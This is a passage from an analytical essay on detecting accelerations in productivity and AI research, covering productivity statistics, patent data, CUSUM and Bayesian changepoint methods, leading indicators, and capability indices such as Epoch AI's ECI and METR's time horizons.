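It is also debatable whether the 1990s brought an acceleration, if that means a lasting rise in the growth rate. Kahn and Rich put growth at 3.2 percent a year in the eight years before the slowdown and 1.65 percent afterward. Eight years of the faster growth left productivity about 13 percent higher than the slower rate would have, and then growth returned to its old pace. Economists who announced faster growth in 1999 were right about the next five years, but the faster growth did not last for the next twenty. On a chart of the period since 1973, the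 episode looks much like a gradual level shift. *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016), from Australia's central bank, finds only one permanent break in the postwar record, a halving of trend growth in the early 1970s.

### The surge in American patents

Patent applications, one measure of research output, also jumped. From 1900 to 1980, American inventors filed between 40,000 and 80,000 applications a year in the United States. By 1995, they were filing about 120,000, according to the NBER's *Stronger Protection or Technological Revolution* (1998). The obvious explanation was the special court for patent appeals that Congress created in 1982, which many people thought favored patent holders. If patents had become more valuable, companies would apply for more of them even if they weren't inventing more.

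Samuel Kortum and Josh Lerner tested this by checking what else each explanation predicted. A friendlier American court should have attracted more applications from foreign inventors too, and it gave Americans no new reason to file abroad. A burst of new technology should have concentrated the growth in a few fields, such as biotechnology and software. Better management of research should have increased American patenting across many fields, both at home and abroad. They found that the last pattern fit best and concluded that Americans really were producing more inventions.

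This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because they reached it by elimination. They had no direct measure of how well companies managed research, so any other cause that raised American patenting broadly would have looked the same. Other researchers found a link to the legal reforms. Gallini (2013) cites Hall and Ziedonis, who argued that the extra patenting might be socially wasteful, as when companies collect patents to use in negotiations with rivals. Both accounts may be partly right, since companies can invent more and patent a larger share of what they invent.

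The method is useful even if the verdict is uncertain. Suppose an AI laboratory's experiment count jumps after it drops an approval rule for large training runs. If dropping the rule caused the jump, the number of large runs should rise while the number of small ones stays on trend. If agents have sped up the work, both should rise. The comparison takes almost no effort as long as the laboratory records the size of each run.

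### AI in the national statistics

Productivity growth picked up again in 2023, to an annual rate of 3.6 percent over the last three quarters of the year, and some commentators credited AI. The Cleveland Fed applied the Kahn–Rich model to data through the third quarter of 2024 and found only a 41 percent probability that the economy had returned to the fast regime, though this was well above the estimates from before the pandemic.

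Revisions again had a large effect. As late as August 2024, the model indicated slow growth. That September, statisticians raised their estimates of average annual growth since late 2019 by 0.21 percentage points for productivity, 0.28 for consumption and 0.35 for pay, all relative to hours worked. The model's probability of fast growth then rose sharply for dates as far back as early 2023. The model had also given several false signals around major turning points such as the 2007–2009 recession. The pandemic figures were so extreme that the Cleveland Fed estimated the model's parameters on data ending in 2019.

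Even if the acceleration was real, AI probably did not cause it. Few companies had adopted generative AI widely in 2023, and the recovery of supply chains after the pandemic is a simpler explanation for part of the gain. This judgment covers 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could do a day's skilled work, so it may not hold for AI's effect on productivity now.

The official statistics may also be missing gains. The Cleveland Fed notes that a constant error in measuring software and other intangible investment would not necessarily change when the model detects a shift. But if the error has grown since 2005, the model could have missed a return to faster growth. David could not find a growing error large enough to explain the slowdown of the 1970s.

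Small effects would be undetectable in any case. Daron Acemoglu argued in 2024 that even optimistic assessments imply a gain from AI of only about 0.1 points a year. If each quarter's reading had independent noise of 1.5 points, as in the simplified calculation above, an 80 percent chance of detecting such a gain would take

(2.8 × 1.5 / 0.1)² = 1,764 quarters

or about 440 years. A gain of one full point would take between four and five years. National statistics are even less use for judging a few AI companies, whose researchers are a tiny part of the workforce. Those companies could double the speed of their research without any visible effect on output per hour in the country as a whole, for the same reason that computers contributed so little in Sichel's early calculation.

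## Raising an alarm as the data arrive

Kahn and Rich recalculated their probabilities with each new quarter of data, which gave their model many chances to raise a false alarm. Any company that watches its own metrics has the same problem, because it has to decide after every reading whether to act, whereas an analyst with a finished record can run a break test just once.

A 5 percent test keeps its 5 percent error rate only if the analyst runs it once, as the Bank of England's *Multivariate methods for monitoring structural change* points out. Suppose nothing has changed, and after each new reading an analyst tests whether the average of all readings so far differs from its old value. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 19 percent after ten readings and 32 percent after 50. *Monitoring Structural Change* (Chu, White and Stinchcombe, 1996) showed that such repeated testing is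 certain to produce a false alarm eventually.

Engineers who monitor live data judge an alarm rule by the average time between false alarms and the average delay in detecting a real change, rather than by a p-value.

### Page's running total

In 1954 the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page proposed a rule for factory inspection that is still in wide use. It is known as CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Let xₜ be how far the reading at time t is above its normal average, in standard deviations. The inspector keeps a running total that starts at zero:

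Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

The alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold h. Subtracting the allowance k from each reading pulls the total back toward zero when readings are ordinary. Inspectors usually set k to half the shift they want to catch, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. The total can't go below zero, because a long quiet period would otherwise build up a deficit that a real rise would first have to cancel.

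*Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from an online textbook, applies the rule to simulated readings whose average rises by 1.3 standard deviations after reading 7. The first ten readings, with k = 0.5, are:

| Reading | x | x − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.96 | −2.46 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.24 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 2.14 | 1.64 | 2.13 |
| 5 | −0.95 | −1.45 | 0.67 |
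| 6 | −0.03 | −0.53 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 1.95 | 1.45 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 1.89 | 1.39 | 2.98 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 1.36 | 4.35 |

With h = 4, the alarm goes off at reading 10, the third after the change. Reading 4 was higher than any of those three readings, but it was a fluke, and the next two readings brought the total back down. A simpler chart that signals only when a single reading is 3 standard deviations from the average would still have missed the change five readings later.

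The alarm is a poor guide to when the change happened. The total last left zero at reading 2, so dating the change from there would put it six readings too early. The alarm also gives only a rough estimate of the change's size. With h = 5, the alarm comes at reading 12, and the textbook's formula then estimates the shift at 1.0 standard deviations instead of 1.3. After an alarm, an analyst still needs to fit a broken line to the record.

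### False alarms against delay

The software company SAS publishes standard tables of how CUSUM performs. These values are for k = 0.5 and a two-sided scheme, which keeps a second total to catch falls:

| Threshold h | Readings between false alarms | Readings to detect a shift of 0.5 standard deviations | Readings to detect a shift of 1 standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59 | 17 | 6.4 |
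| 4 | 168 | 27 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 465 | 38 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 1,277 | 51 | 12.4 |

With h = 4, a monthly metric produces a false alarm about every 14 years, and a shift of one standard deviation takes about eight months to detect. Raising h by 1 makes false alarms almost three times as rare and adds only two months to that delay. For a shift of half a standard deviation, however, each increase of 1 in h from 4 upward adds about a year to the delay.

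A better rule would not remove this trade-off. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a 2021 review, reports that no rule with the same false alarm rate has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM. That worst case is pessimistic, and the proof assumes the analyst knows how readings behave before and after the change. Still, a company that wants much faster detection at the same false alarm rate mostly needs better data.

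More frequent data do not necessarily speed up detection. If weekly errors are independent, a weekly figure is about twice as noisy as a monthly average, so a shift of one monthly standard deviation is only about half a weekly standard deviation. With k = 0.25 and h = 10, which suit this smaller shift, SAS's table gives a delay of 37 weeks, or 8.4 months, the same as with monthly readings and h = 4. The only gain is that false alarms come every 20 years instead of every 14.

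When a shift is especially likely at a known moment, it can help to give the total a head start by setting it to h/2 instead of zero. An inspector might do this after restarting a repaired machine, in case the repair failed. With h = 5, the head start cuts the average delay for a one-sigma shift from 10.4 readings to 6.4 if the shift is there from the start, and reduces the time between false alarms only from 465 readings to 430. An AI company could do the same when it gives staff a new model. But these figures are for a single restart, and a company that resets the total with every release, perhaps every two months, would get many more false alarms.

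To watch for acceleration, the analyst has to apply CUSUM to the difference between each reading and the forecast from the old trend. In the earlier example, a capability index's growth speeds up by 14 points a year, with a reading every two months and noise of 3 points. The gap between reading and forecast therefore grows by an average of 0.78 standard deviations per reading. Ignoring noise, the CUSUM total after each reading is 0.28, 1.33, 3.17 and then 5.78, so the alarm comes at the fourth reading, eight months after the change. If the speedup is half as large, the alarm takes a year. A large enough one-time gain would also trigger the alarm.

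An inaccurate forecast can also cause false alarms. If the analyst underestimates the old trend by 0.05 standard deviations a month, readings drift one standard deviation above the forecast in 20 months, and the alarm follows within a few months even though the pace never changed. The table values also depend on the noise. *Statistical Process Control* (Knoth, 2024) provides software that calculates them for independent, normally distributed readings, including readings with a drifting average. Autocorrelated noise makes false alarms more frequent than the tables indicate.

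### Fourteen metrics at once

An organization that watches many metrics gets false alarms from all of them. If a company tracked the fourteen that Chan and colleagues propose, and they were independent monthly series with k = 0.5 and h = 4, it should expect a false alarm every

168 / 14 = 12 months

and the chance of at least one in a given year would be about 63 percent.

If the company watches only for rises, it halves the number of false alarms without detecting rises any later. Raising h to 6 reduces false alarms to one every 7.6 years, but a one-sigma shift in any one metric then takes a year to detect instead of eight months. The added delay may be shorter in practice, because a real acceleration should move several metrics, and the first to cross the threshold will usually do so sooner than average.

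Real metrics aren't independent of each other either. The number of experiments, agent runtime and the amount of merged code all fall during an outage and recover together afterward, so their false alarms come in clusters. Five alarms in one month are much weaker evidence than five independent ones, especially if the company changed its logging system that month.

### Updating the probability of a change

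CUSUM gives the analyst only an alarm or no alarm. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, describe how to calculate the probability that a change has happened and update it with each reading. Fearnhead and Liu independently developed a similar method that year, according to *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013).

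The method tracks the run length r, which is the number of readings since the last changepoint. Nobody knows r for certain, so the analyst keeps a probability for every possible value. The analyst also has to choose a hazard rate H, the chance of a changepoint at any given reading. If changes come every λ readings on average, H = 1/λ. When a new reading x arrives, there are five steps:

1. For each run length r, calculate how probable x was, judging only by the readings in that run. Call this πᵣ.
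2. Multiply P(r) × πᵣ × (1 − H). This is the weight of the possibility that the run continues, so its length becomes r + 1.
3. Add up P(r) × πᵣ × H over all r. This is the weight of the possibility that a changepoint has just occurred, so the run length becomes zero.
4. Divide all the weights by their total, so that they become probabilities.
5. Add x to the data for each continuing run and update the estimate of its average.

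Suppose a monthly metric has long had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the analyst thinks that a new average could be anywhere in a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Then the metric comes in at exactly 2 for five months running. The probability that a change has happened rises as follows:

| Reading | With H = 0.02 | With H = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 0.6% |
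| 2 | 24% | 3% |
| 3 | 64% | 15% |
| 4 | 92% | 52% |
| 5 | 99% | 88% |

The first high reading is weak evidence of a change, since it is about 2.2 times as probable after a change as before it. Later readings are stronger evidence because the prediction for the new run is by then based on that run's own data and is near 2. By the fourth reading, the observed value is more than six times as probable under the longest new run as under the old run.

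The two columns differ only in the prior. After four months, an analyst who expects a change about every four years (H = 0.02) is fairly sure that one has occurred, while an analyst who expects one about every 40 years puts the chance near 50%. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) treats λ as a sensitivity setting for this reason. An analyst can tune it to get an acceptable rate of false alarms, but the output then no longer reflects what the analyst believes.

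The result also depends on the prior for the new average. If the analyst allows for enormous changes by using a standard deviation of 10 instead of 2, a first reading of 2 becomes slight evidence against a change, because the wider prior spreads probability over so many possible new averages that the old average predicts the reading better.

Adams and MacKay tested their method on 4,050 measurements from drilling a well, three years of daily stock returns and more than a century of coal mine disasters. With long records, the data can outweigh a poor choice of prior. If an AI company has only two years of monthly figures, its result might depend mainly on H, which it has very little history to estimate.

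The method also assumes that the readings within each run are independent and have the same distribution. A metric that grows steadily breaks this assumption, so the method would find one change after another. The analyst can subtract the old trend first or fit a separate line to each run. Fitting separate lines is better suited to detecting acceleration but takes more readings.

### What economists learned about leading indicators

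An organization could get an earlier warning by watching something that changes before the quantity it cares about. The economists Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns pioneered this approach in 1938 at the National Bureau of Economic Research, where they looked for statistics that turned before the American economy did. *How Reliable Are Recession Prediction Models?* (1999) describes how later researchers spent decades studying data to design an index that warns of recessions in advance.

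There is good reason to expect some indicators to change before the rest of the economy. A factory manager who expects fewer orders can cut workers' hours this week but usually waits before dismissing anyone, so hours fall before employment does. A builder needs a permit before hiring a crew. Stock prices are less dependable, because investors are often wrong about future profits. An indicator with no such explanation may have changed before past recessions by coincidence.

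James Stock and Mark Watson built one of the most careful indexes, which estimated the probability that the American economy would be in recession six months later. Its first real test was the recession that began in 1990. In *A Procedure for Predicting Recessions With Leading Indicators* (1992), they report that their model failed to predict the sharp declines of October and November that year. They attribute much of the error to the model's use of financial variables, which are most useful when tight monetary policy helps cause the recession. Monetary policy in 1990 was not particularly tight.

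Stock and Watson then checked 45 other indicators. Almost all had missed the 1990 recession, and the few that predicted it had given unclear signals before the recessions of the 1970s and 1980s. Choosing indicators because they predicted the 1990 recession would therefore have meant choosing ones with a poor earlier record. In *How Did Leading Indicator Forecasts Do During the 2001 Recession?* (2003), they found that stock prices, interest rate spreads and unemployment claims had pointed to slower growth in 2001, but that no indicator had predicted how sharp the slowdown would be.

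Indicators can also look better in hindsight because statisticians revise the data. In *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, Diebold and Rudebusch (1991) tested the main American leading index using only the figures forecasters had at the time. According to a summary by McGuckin and Ozyildirim of the Conference Board, which now publishes the index, it helped to predict industrial production on revised historical data but not in real time. The revised version benefits from later corrections, and sometimes from new components chosen after the old ones had failed.

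Later research partly reversed this finding. Heij, van Dijk and Groenen (2009) found that the index did predict industrial production in real time. The published version, *Real-time macroeconomic forecasting with leading indicators*, covers 1989 to 2009 and adds that combining real-time values of the index with final values of production hides this predictive power. So an unrealistic test can make an indicator look worse as well as better. The index was less useful for predicting a broader measure of economic activity, which suggests that an indicator that predicts one target well may not predict another.

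### A false recession warning and a failed flu tracker

The same index gave a prolonged false alarm from the summer of 2022, signaling a recession that never came. Reuters' *Leading economic index no longer signals US recession* (2024) reports that in January 2024 the index fell for the 23rd month in a row, to its lowest level since April 2020. A business that delayed hiring until the signal ended would have waited about a year and a half.

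The Conference Board withdrew the warning in February 2024 while the index was still falling. It says its rule requires both a steep enough fall over six months and weakness in most of the ten components. By January, six of the ten had contributed positively over the previous six months. The Conference Board's *About the Leading Economic Index and the Coincident Economic Index* (2024) attributes that month's fall to shorter working hours in manufacturing and to a negative yield spread, meaning that long-term interest rates were below short-term ones. There were reasons to expect these components to change before the wider economy did, but a decline in manufacturing hours need not spread to the rest of the economy.

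Having far more data does not solve the problem either. Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing doctors for flu-like illness, without waiting for official reports. *The Parable of Google Flu* reports that by February 2013 the system was predicting more than twice as many such visits as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated.

Google's engineers had searched 50 million terms for the ones that best matched 1,152 data points. Many terms matched by chance or because they were seasonal, and the engineers had to remove searches about high school basketball, which is also popular in winter. The first version then missed the 2009 flu pandemic, which began outside the usual season. The revised version's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in late August 2011.

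Google was also changing the behavior it was measuring. In 2011 its search engine began to suggest related searches, and in 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Both changes probably led people to make more flu-related searches even when no more of them were ill. AI companies are in a similar position because they build the tools whose use they count.

Even so, the search data had some value when combined with the CDC's figures. From 2011 to 2013, a forecast based only on the CDC's figures from earlier weeks had an average error about a third smaller than Google's. Combining the two, and correcting for Google's recent errors, brought the average error to less than half of Google's. A leading indicator may be worth keeping even if it does badly alone, as long as someone regularly checks it against the slower, more reliable measure.

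### Which AI measures should move first

In AI research, measures of earlier steps toward a better model should change sooner. When agents improve, agent runtime should change first, as researchers give them more work. The time from idea to result and the number of experiments should follow. Capability indices should change last, because the experiments must produce better training methods before the company can train a model with them.

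The earliest measures are also the least closely tied to useful research, so the time from idea to result may be the best compromise. A company can measure it every week, though it would have to define "idea" and "result" consistently.

These measures give early warning of only one kind of acceleration. If a new training method or a larger computing cluster speeds up progress, agent runtime may not change beforehand. Stock and Watson had the same problem with the 1990 recession, which had a different cause from the recessions their financial variables predicted well. A company that wants to detect any kind of acceleration also needs to track its computing power and the efficiency of its training methods.

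A lead that has appeared only once or twice is weak evidence. Suppose a company tracks 30 metrics, and each has a one-in-five chance of jumping by coincidence in the six months before an acceleration. On average, six of them will seem to have predicted the first acceleration:

30 × 0.2 = 6

After a second acceleration, an average of 30 × 0.2² = 1.2 metrics will have a perfect record through luck alone. This expected number drops to 0.01 only after about five accelerations. Even for a single metric chosen in advance, two successes out of two prove little, since a metric that leads only 22 percent of accelerations has a 5 percent chance of getting the first two right.

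Economists can test their indicators against about a dozen American recessions since World War II, and the indicators still failed in 1990 and 2022. AI researchers have at most a few accelerations to test against, the clearest of which followed the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Most of the relevant metrics can't be tested even against that one. For example, OpenAI's count of experiments starts in January 2025, and its researchers hardly used agents in 2024. Anthropic already uses a leading indicator in its monitoring, but no company has a long enough record to show how reliable such an indicator is.

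Companies could get more test cases by studying their teams separately. If a new agent reaches ten teams in different months, analysts can check whether heavier use on each team comes before faster results on that team. The teams share the same models and computers, so they are not ten independent accelerations. But analysts could still learn from them whether results usually speed up one month or six months after use rises, which they could not learn from a single company-wide jump.

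A company should also save a copy of its metrics every month as they stood. Storage is cheap, and without these copies nobody can later repeat Diebold and Rudebusch's test. If the company improves its success classifier in 2027 and recalculates the 2026 figures, the corrected series may seem to give a clear early warning that nobody could have seen in the original.

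## Capability indices and the break of 2024

Early indicators such as code counts and staff surveys need checking against the finished models, because if an AI company's research speeds up, its models should eventually improve faster. Todd therefore considers an upward curve in benchmark results the clearest signal of an acceleration. Outsiders can also run many benchmarks without access to the company's logs.

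Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the best models all score near the maximum and their scores no longer distinguish them. Analysts therefore have to combine many benchmarks into one scale to see whether progress has changed pace over a longer period.

### How a capability index works

The usual method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who took different exams. In a common version, the chance that a model solves an item is

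P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The slope a determines how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. When θ equals b, the chance is 50 percent. An item can be a single question or a whole benchmark. For a benchmark, P is the expected score.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) treats each benchmark as an item. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes: 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks. Suppose one model has taken only ARC-AGI and scored 72 percent. Solving the formula for θ gives

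θ = 145.4 + ln(0.72/0.28)/0.21 ≈ 150

A second model has taken only WeirdML and scored 59 percent. The same calculation with a slope of 0.08 also gives about 150, so the two models are equally capable according to the index, even though they took different tests and got different scores.

The difficulties and slopes aren't known beforehand, so Epoch AI estimates them together with the abilities, using only the benchmark scores. It then sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that a model's ECI can change when results for other models come in, because everything is estimated together. The index's past values therefore keep being revised, as those of productivity statistics are.

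Equal gains on this scale do not produce equal gains in scores:

| ECI | Expected WeirdML score | Expected ARC-AGI score |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Raising a capability index barely raises a benchmark score when the index is already far above the benchmark's difficulty. For example, going from 170 to 175 would raise the expected ARC-AGI score only from 99.4 to 99.8 percent.

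Equal gains on the scale may not be equal steps of progress. The logistic formula spaces the points so that each one multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, but researchers may not find each point equally hard to gain or equally useful. An analyst could stretch the upper half of the scale, adjust the formula to match, and fit the scores exactly as well, but a trend that was straight on the original scale would then bend on the new one.

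### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In its April 2026 test, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from results on WeirdML's second version. One curve was a single straight line, and another used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. A third allowed a break wherever one best fit the data. The other five were smooth accelerating curves, ranging from one slightly steeper than a line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

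Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they forecast later models, starting with at least four or five points and refitting after each new one. For the ECI, the first forecast used data up to June 2024. Its main measure was the average error over the next six months, a period Epoch AI chose in advance.

It also prepared the data in four ways:

- only models that set a new record when they came out
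- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind
- the best score available on each day
- daily values interpolated between records

The broad conclusions were the same each time. To test how firm the rankings were, Epoch AI reran the comparison with one observation or a block of days left out at a time. It counted a rival curve among the best if that curve beat the leader in at least 5 percent of the reruns. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate check, not a formal statistical test.

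The pair of lines predicted best on three of the four metrics. The line for reasoning models began with a jump and rose two to three times as steeply. This model benefited from hindsight, because by April 2026 it was clear that reasoning models had succeeded and where to divide the data. Several smooth curves also predicted well, so the test favors acceleration over a single straight line but doesn't settle the growth rate. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, similarly found four curves that fitted METR's data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

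In an update using data from September 1, 2026, Epoch AI put the pace of progress at 14 ECI points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning ones. When the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, their trend line started 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models, which is about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning pace.

### Why WeirdML showed no acceleration

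On the WeirdML index, a single straight line predicted best. This may mean the acceleration was narrow. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and AI companies had not focused their recent reinforcement learning on this kind of task. The other three metrics rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well.

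The WeirdML data may also have been too thin to reveal a change, because they include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era. Suppose the index had a reading every two months with 3 points of noise, as in the earlier example, and its pace really rose from 6 to 14 points a year. With one year of earlier data, the standard error of the slope change could never fall below

√(12 × 3² / 6) ≈ 4.2 points a year

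however long the later record became. A standard test would then detect the change less than half the time.

More benchmarks of skills that companies do not train models for would help decide between these explanations. METR took a step toward this in its November 2026 update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design AI evaluations, and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit the idea of narrow progress, but they show only that models were weak at judgment in late 2026, and models could still have been improving at it faster than before.

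### Frequent releases and targeted training

More frequent releases can make steady progress seem to speed up. If a company's best internal model gains 6 points a year and the company releases its best model every six months, the best public model is on average three months old. Switching to a release every two months cuts that to one month, so the public score gains an extra two months of progress, or 1 point. That one-time gain is much too small to explain a jump of 4.7 points, and it wouldn't produce a lasting change in slope.

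Targeted training is a more serious concern. *How to game the METR plot*, a 2025 forum post, points out that AI developers are trying to improve on the kinds of tasks METR uses. If companies began to train much harder on tested skills in 2024, all the metrics would accelerate together even if other abilities stayed on their old trend. A critic of METR's chart argues in Transformer that agreement between benchmarks proves little, because the same companies train for all of them and many of the benchmarks' task times are also guesses.

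Epoch AI's three positive results also partly rely on the same evidence, because the ECI and the mathematics index both use FrontierMath and a set of mock competition problems. The gains in mathematics and programming could still be real and important for AI research, which needs a lot of both, but they are weaker evidence that AI became better at everything.

### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizon replaces abstract difficulty with the time a task takes a person. For a task that takes t minutes, the formula is

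ln(P/(1 − P)) = α − β log₂ t

where α reflects the model's ability and β how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model has a 50 percent chance of success when t = 2^(α/β), and this is its time horizon. For GPT-4 it is about four minutes.

The formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's results for 26 AI models and 228 software tasks. They replaced the formula's straight line with a flexible curve and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicted results on unseen tasks better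 than the straight line did on all twelve measures they used.

By Anthropic's figures, its best model had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024 and an hour and a half a year later. Its best model therefore crossed the flat stretch around the time of the apparent acceleration, so a modest improvement could have looked like a large one.

But this probably does not explain the bend in METR's series. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's straight line does not capture the flat stretch, so its horizons behave like ability scores expressed in units of time. They are misleading as literal task lengths in that range, but their trend does not depend on the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

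The human times are also uncertain. About four engineers typically attempted each task, and METR averaged the successful times. For 29 percent of the tasks, it had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version.

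As with the staff surveys, a constant bias factor leaves the growth rate unchanged, so only errors that grow with task length can distort the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to stronger engineers. Suppose that, as a result, a task measured at 12 hours would take a typical engineer 24 hours, while four-minute tasks were timed correctly. The increase from the shorter task to the longer one would then be 8.5 doublings instead of 7.5, and the true doubling time would be about 12 percent shorter than measured.

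A change of tasks has already had a larger effect. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days, which raises the implied growth from about 10-fold to 17-fold a year. On a log scale the slope rose by 22 percent, a substantial change but far smaller than the two- to threefold change that Epoch AI found. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty.

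### Stronger models are harder to measure

Measurement is weakest for the newest models, where another acceleration would appear. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range covers 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months. The model could do so many of the tasks that few were left to locate its limit.

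Results near this limit also depend more on the analyst's choices. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modeling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent but affected earlier ones less. A correction like this flattens the end of the curve even though no model has changed.

The ECI has similar problems. In the September data, the 90 percent interval was 2.8 points wide for OpenAI's o1 and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5. At the recent pace, 6.4 points is more than five months of progress. The interval is wider for Claude Fable 5 partly because its score is farther from those of the two models that fix the scale.

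Epoch AI has since revised the index. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the new version gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. It produces many plausible sets of abilities, difficulties and slopes instead of one best fit. An analyst can count how often one model ranks above another across these sets, which is more informative than checking whether their intervals overlap. The same approach could give a range for a change in the trend's slope. Epoch AI's April and September results used the older index, so repeating the test on the new one would be a useful check.

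The revision leaves at least one arbitrary choice in place. A score of 100 percent would imply infinite ability, so Epoch AI lowers it to 99.9 percent before fitting. Tim H (2026) drew attention to this step in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. If ARC-AGI were the only evidence, a score of 99.9 percent would put a model at 178, whereas 99 percent would put it at 167. Other benchmarks reduce the effect, and Epoch AI includes only models with at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent. But the choice matters most for the strongest models, because they have the most scores of 100 percent.

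Harder tests are the obvious remedy, but they add uncertainty of their own. METR's November update added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and the lengths of longer tasks are more likely to be estimated than timed. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty might flatten or steepen again beyond the current range of about 30 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

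### What changed in 2024

The jump is easier to defend than the steeper slope. In Epoch AI's September data, the record-setting non-reasoning models score between 126 and 138, and the reasoning models between 137 and 162. The two groups barely overlap, so if points were easier to gain above 137, steady progress would look like a faster trend. METR's series also steepens, but it uses the same kind of logistic formula, so it is only partial reassurance. The jump is less exposed to this problem because stretching the scale cannot reverse the order of two models. In December 2024, o1 scored 142.7, while the best new non-reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 135.2.

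The old pace of 6 points a year also depends heavily on GPT-4. Record-setting non-reasoning models gained only 0.3 points in the year after its release in March 2023, then 11 points in the following year. Without GPT-4, the non-reasoning trend is about 11 points a year, not far below the 14 for reasoning models. GPT-4's score is uncertain, with an interval from 121 to 130, but dropping it after seeing the data is hardly a fair test. The April analysis depended less on GPT-4 because it also included GPT-3.5 from 2022. Still, the faster trend may have begun before the first reasoning models. Todd notes that Epoch AI itself had dated it to early 2024.

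Epoch AI does not attribute the change to a single cause. Companies used more reinforcement learning, trained models to reason at length before answering, and let them use more computing power on each question. These changes came within a few months of each other, so the index cannot separate their effects.

AI agents are an unlikely cause of the 2024 break because they did little research at the time. Anthropic's engineers were merging code at about their old rate in 2024, and OpenAI's researchers hardly used agents. People developed the new training methods, and the models then improved faster. A capability index can therefore speed up sharply without any automation of research.

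Agents became common in AI research only after the 2024 break, but the ECI's growth rate had not clearly changed again by the summer of 2026. The best score rose by about 15 points a year both from o1-mini to GPT-5 and from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The second period lasted only ten months, which may be too short to reveal a modest speedup. The pace of 2025 is a better baseline for detecting one than the pace of 2023, because comparing with 2023 would mean crediting agents with an acceleration that began before researchers used them.

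## The 2026 assessment of Anthropic and the question of cause

The best public ECI score showed no clear second speedup by the summer of 2026, but Anthropic had already seen one in its own models. When it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic said that scores on AECI, its version of the index that also covers unreleased models, were rising more steeply than before. It attributed the change to human research, not help from AI.

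People inside a company, unlike outsiders, can often name the discoveries behind a better model. But they can't tell from that alone how much AI contributed to each discovery. A researcher may have the idea for a new training method and still need an AI agent to run the twenty experiments that show it works. In November 2026, after eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data, METR judged that AI was by then responsible for most of the speedup.

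### What METR saw and concluded

METR had access from August 12 to October 29, 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests but gave METR more than METR had expected. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which METR lists metrics on both stages of training, the computing power each used, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of AI speedup, and forecasts for a future model. According to Lorica, METR also studied staffing data and interviewed about 15 employees. It did not ask to use the unreleased models, so it had to take their scores from Anthropic's records.

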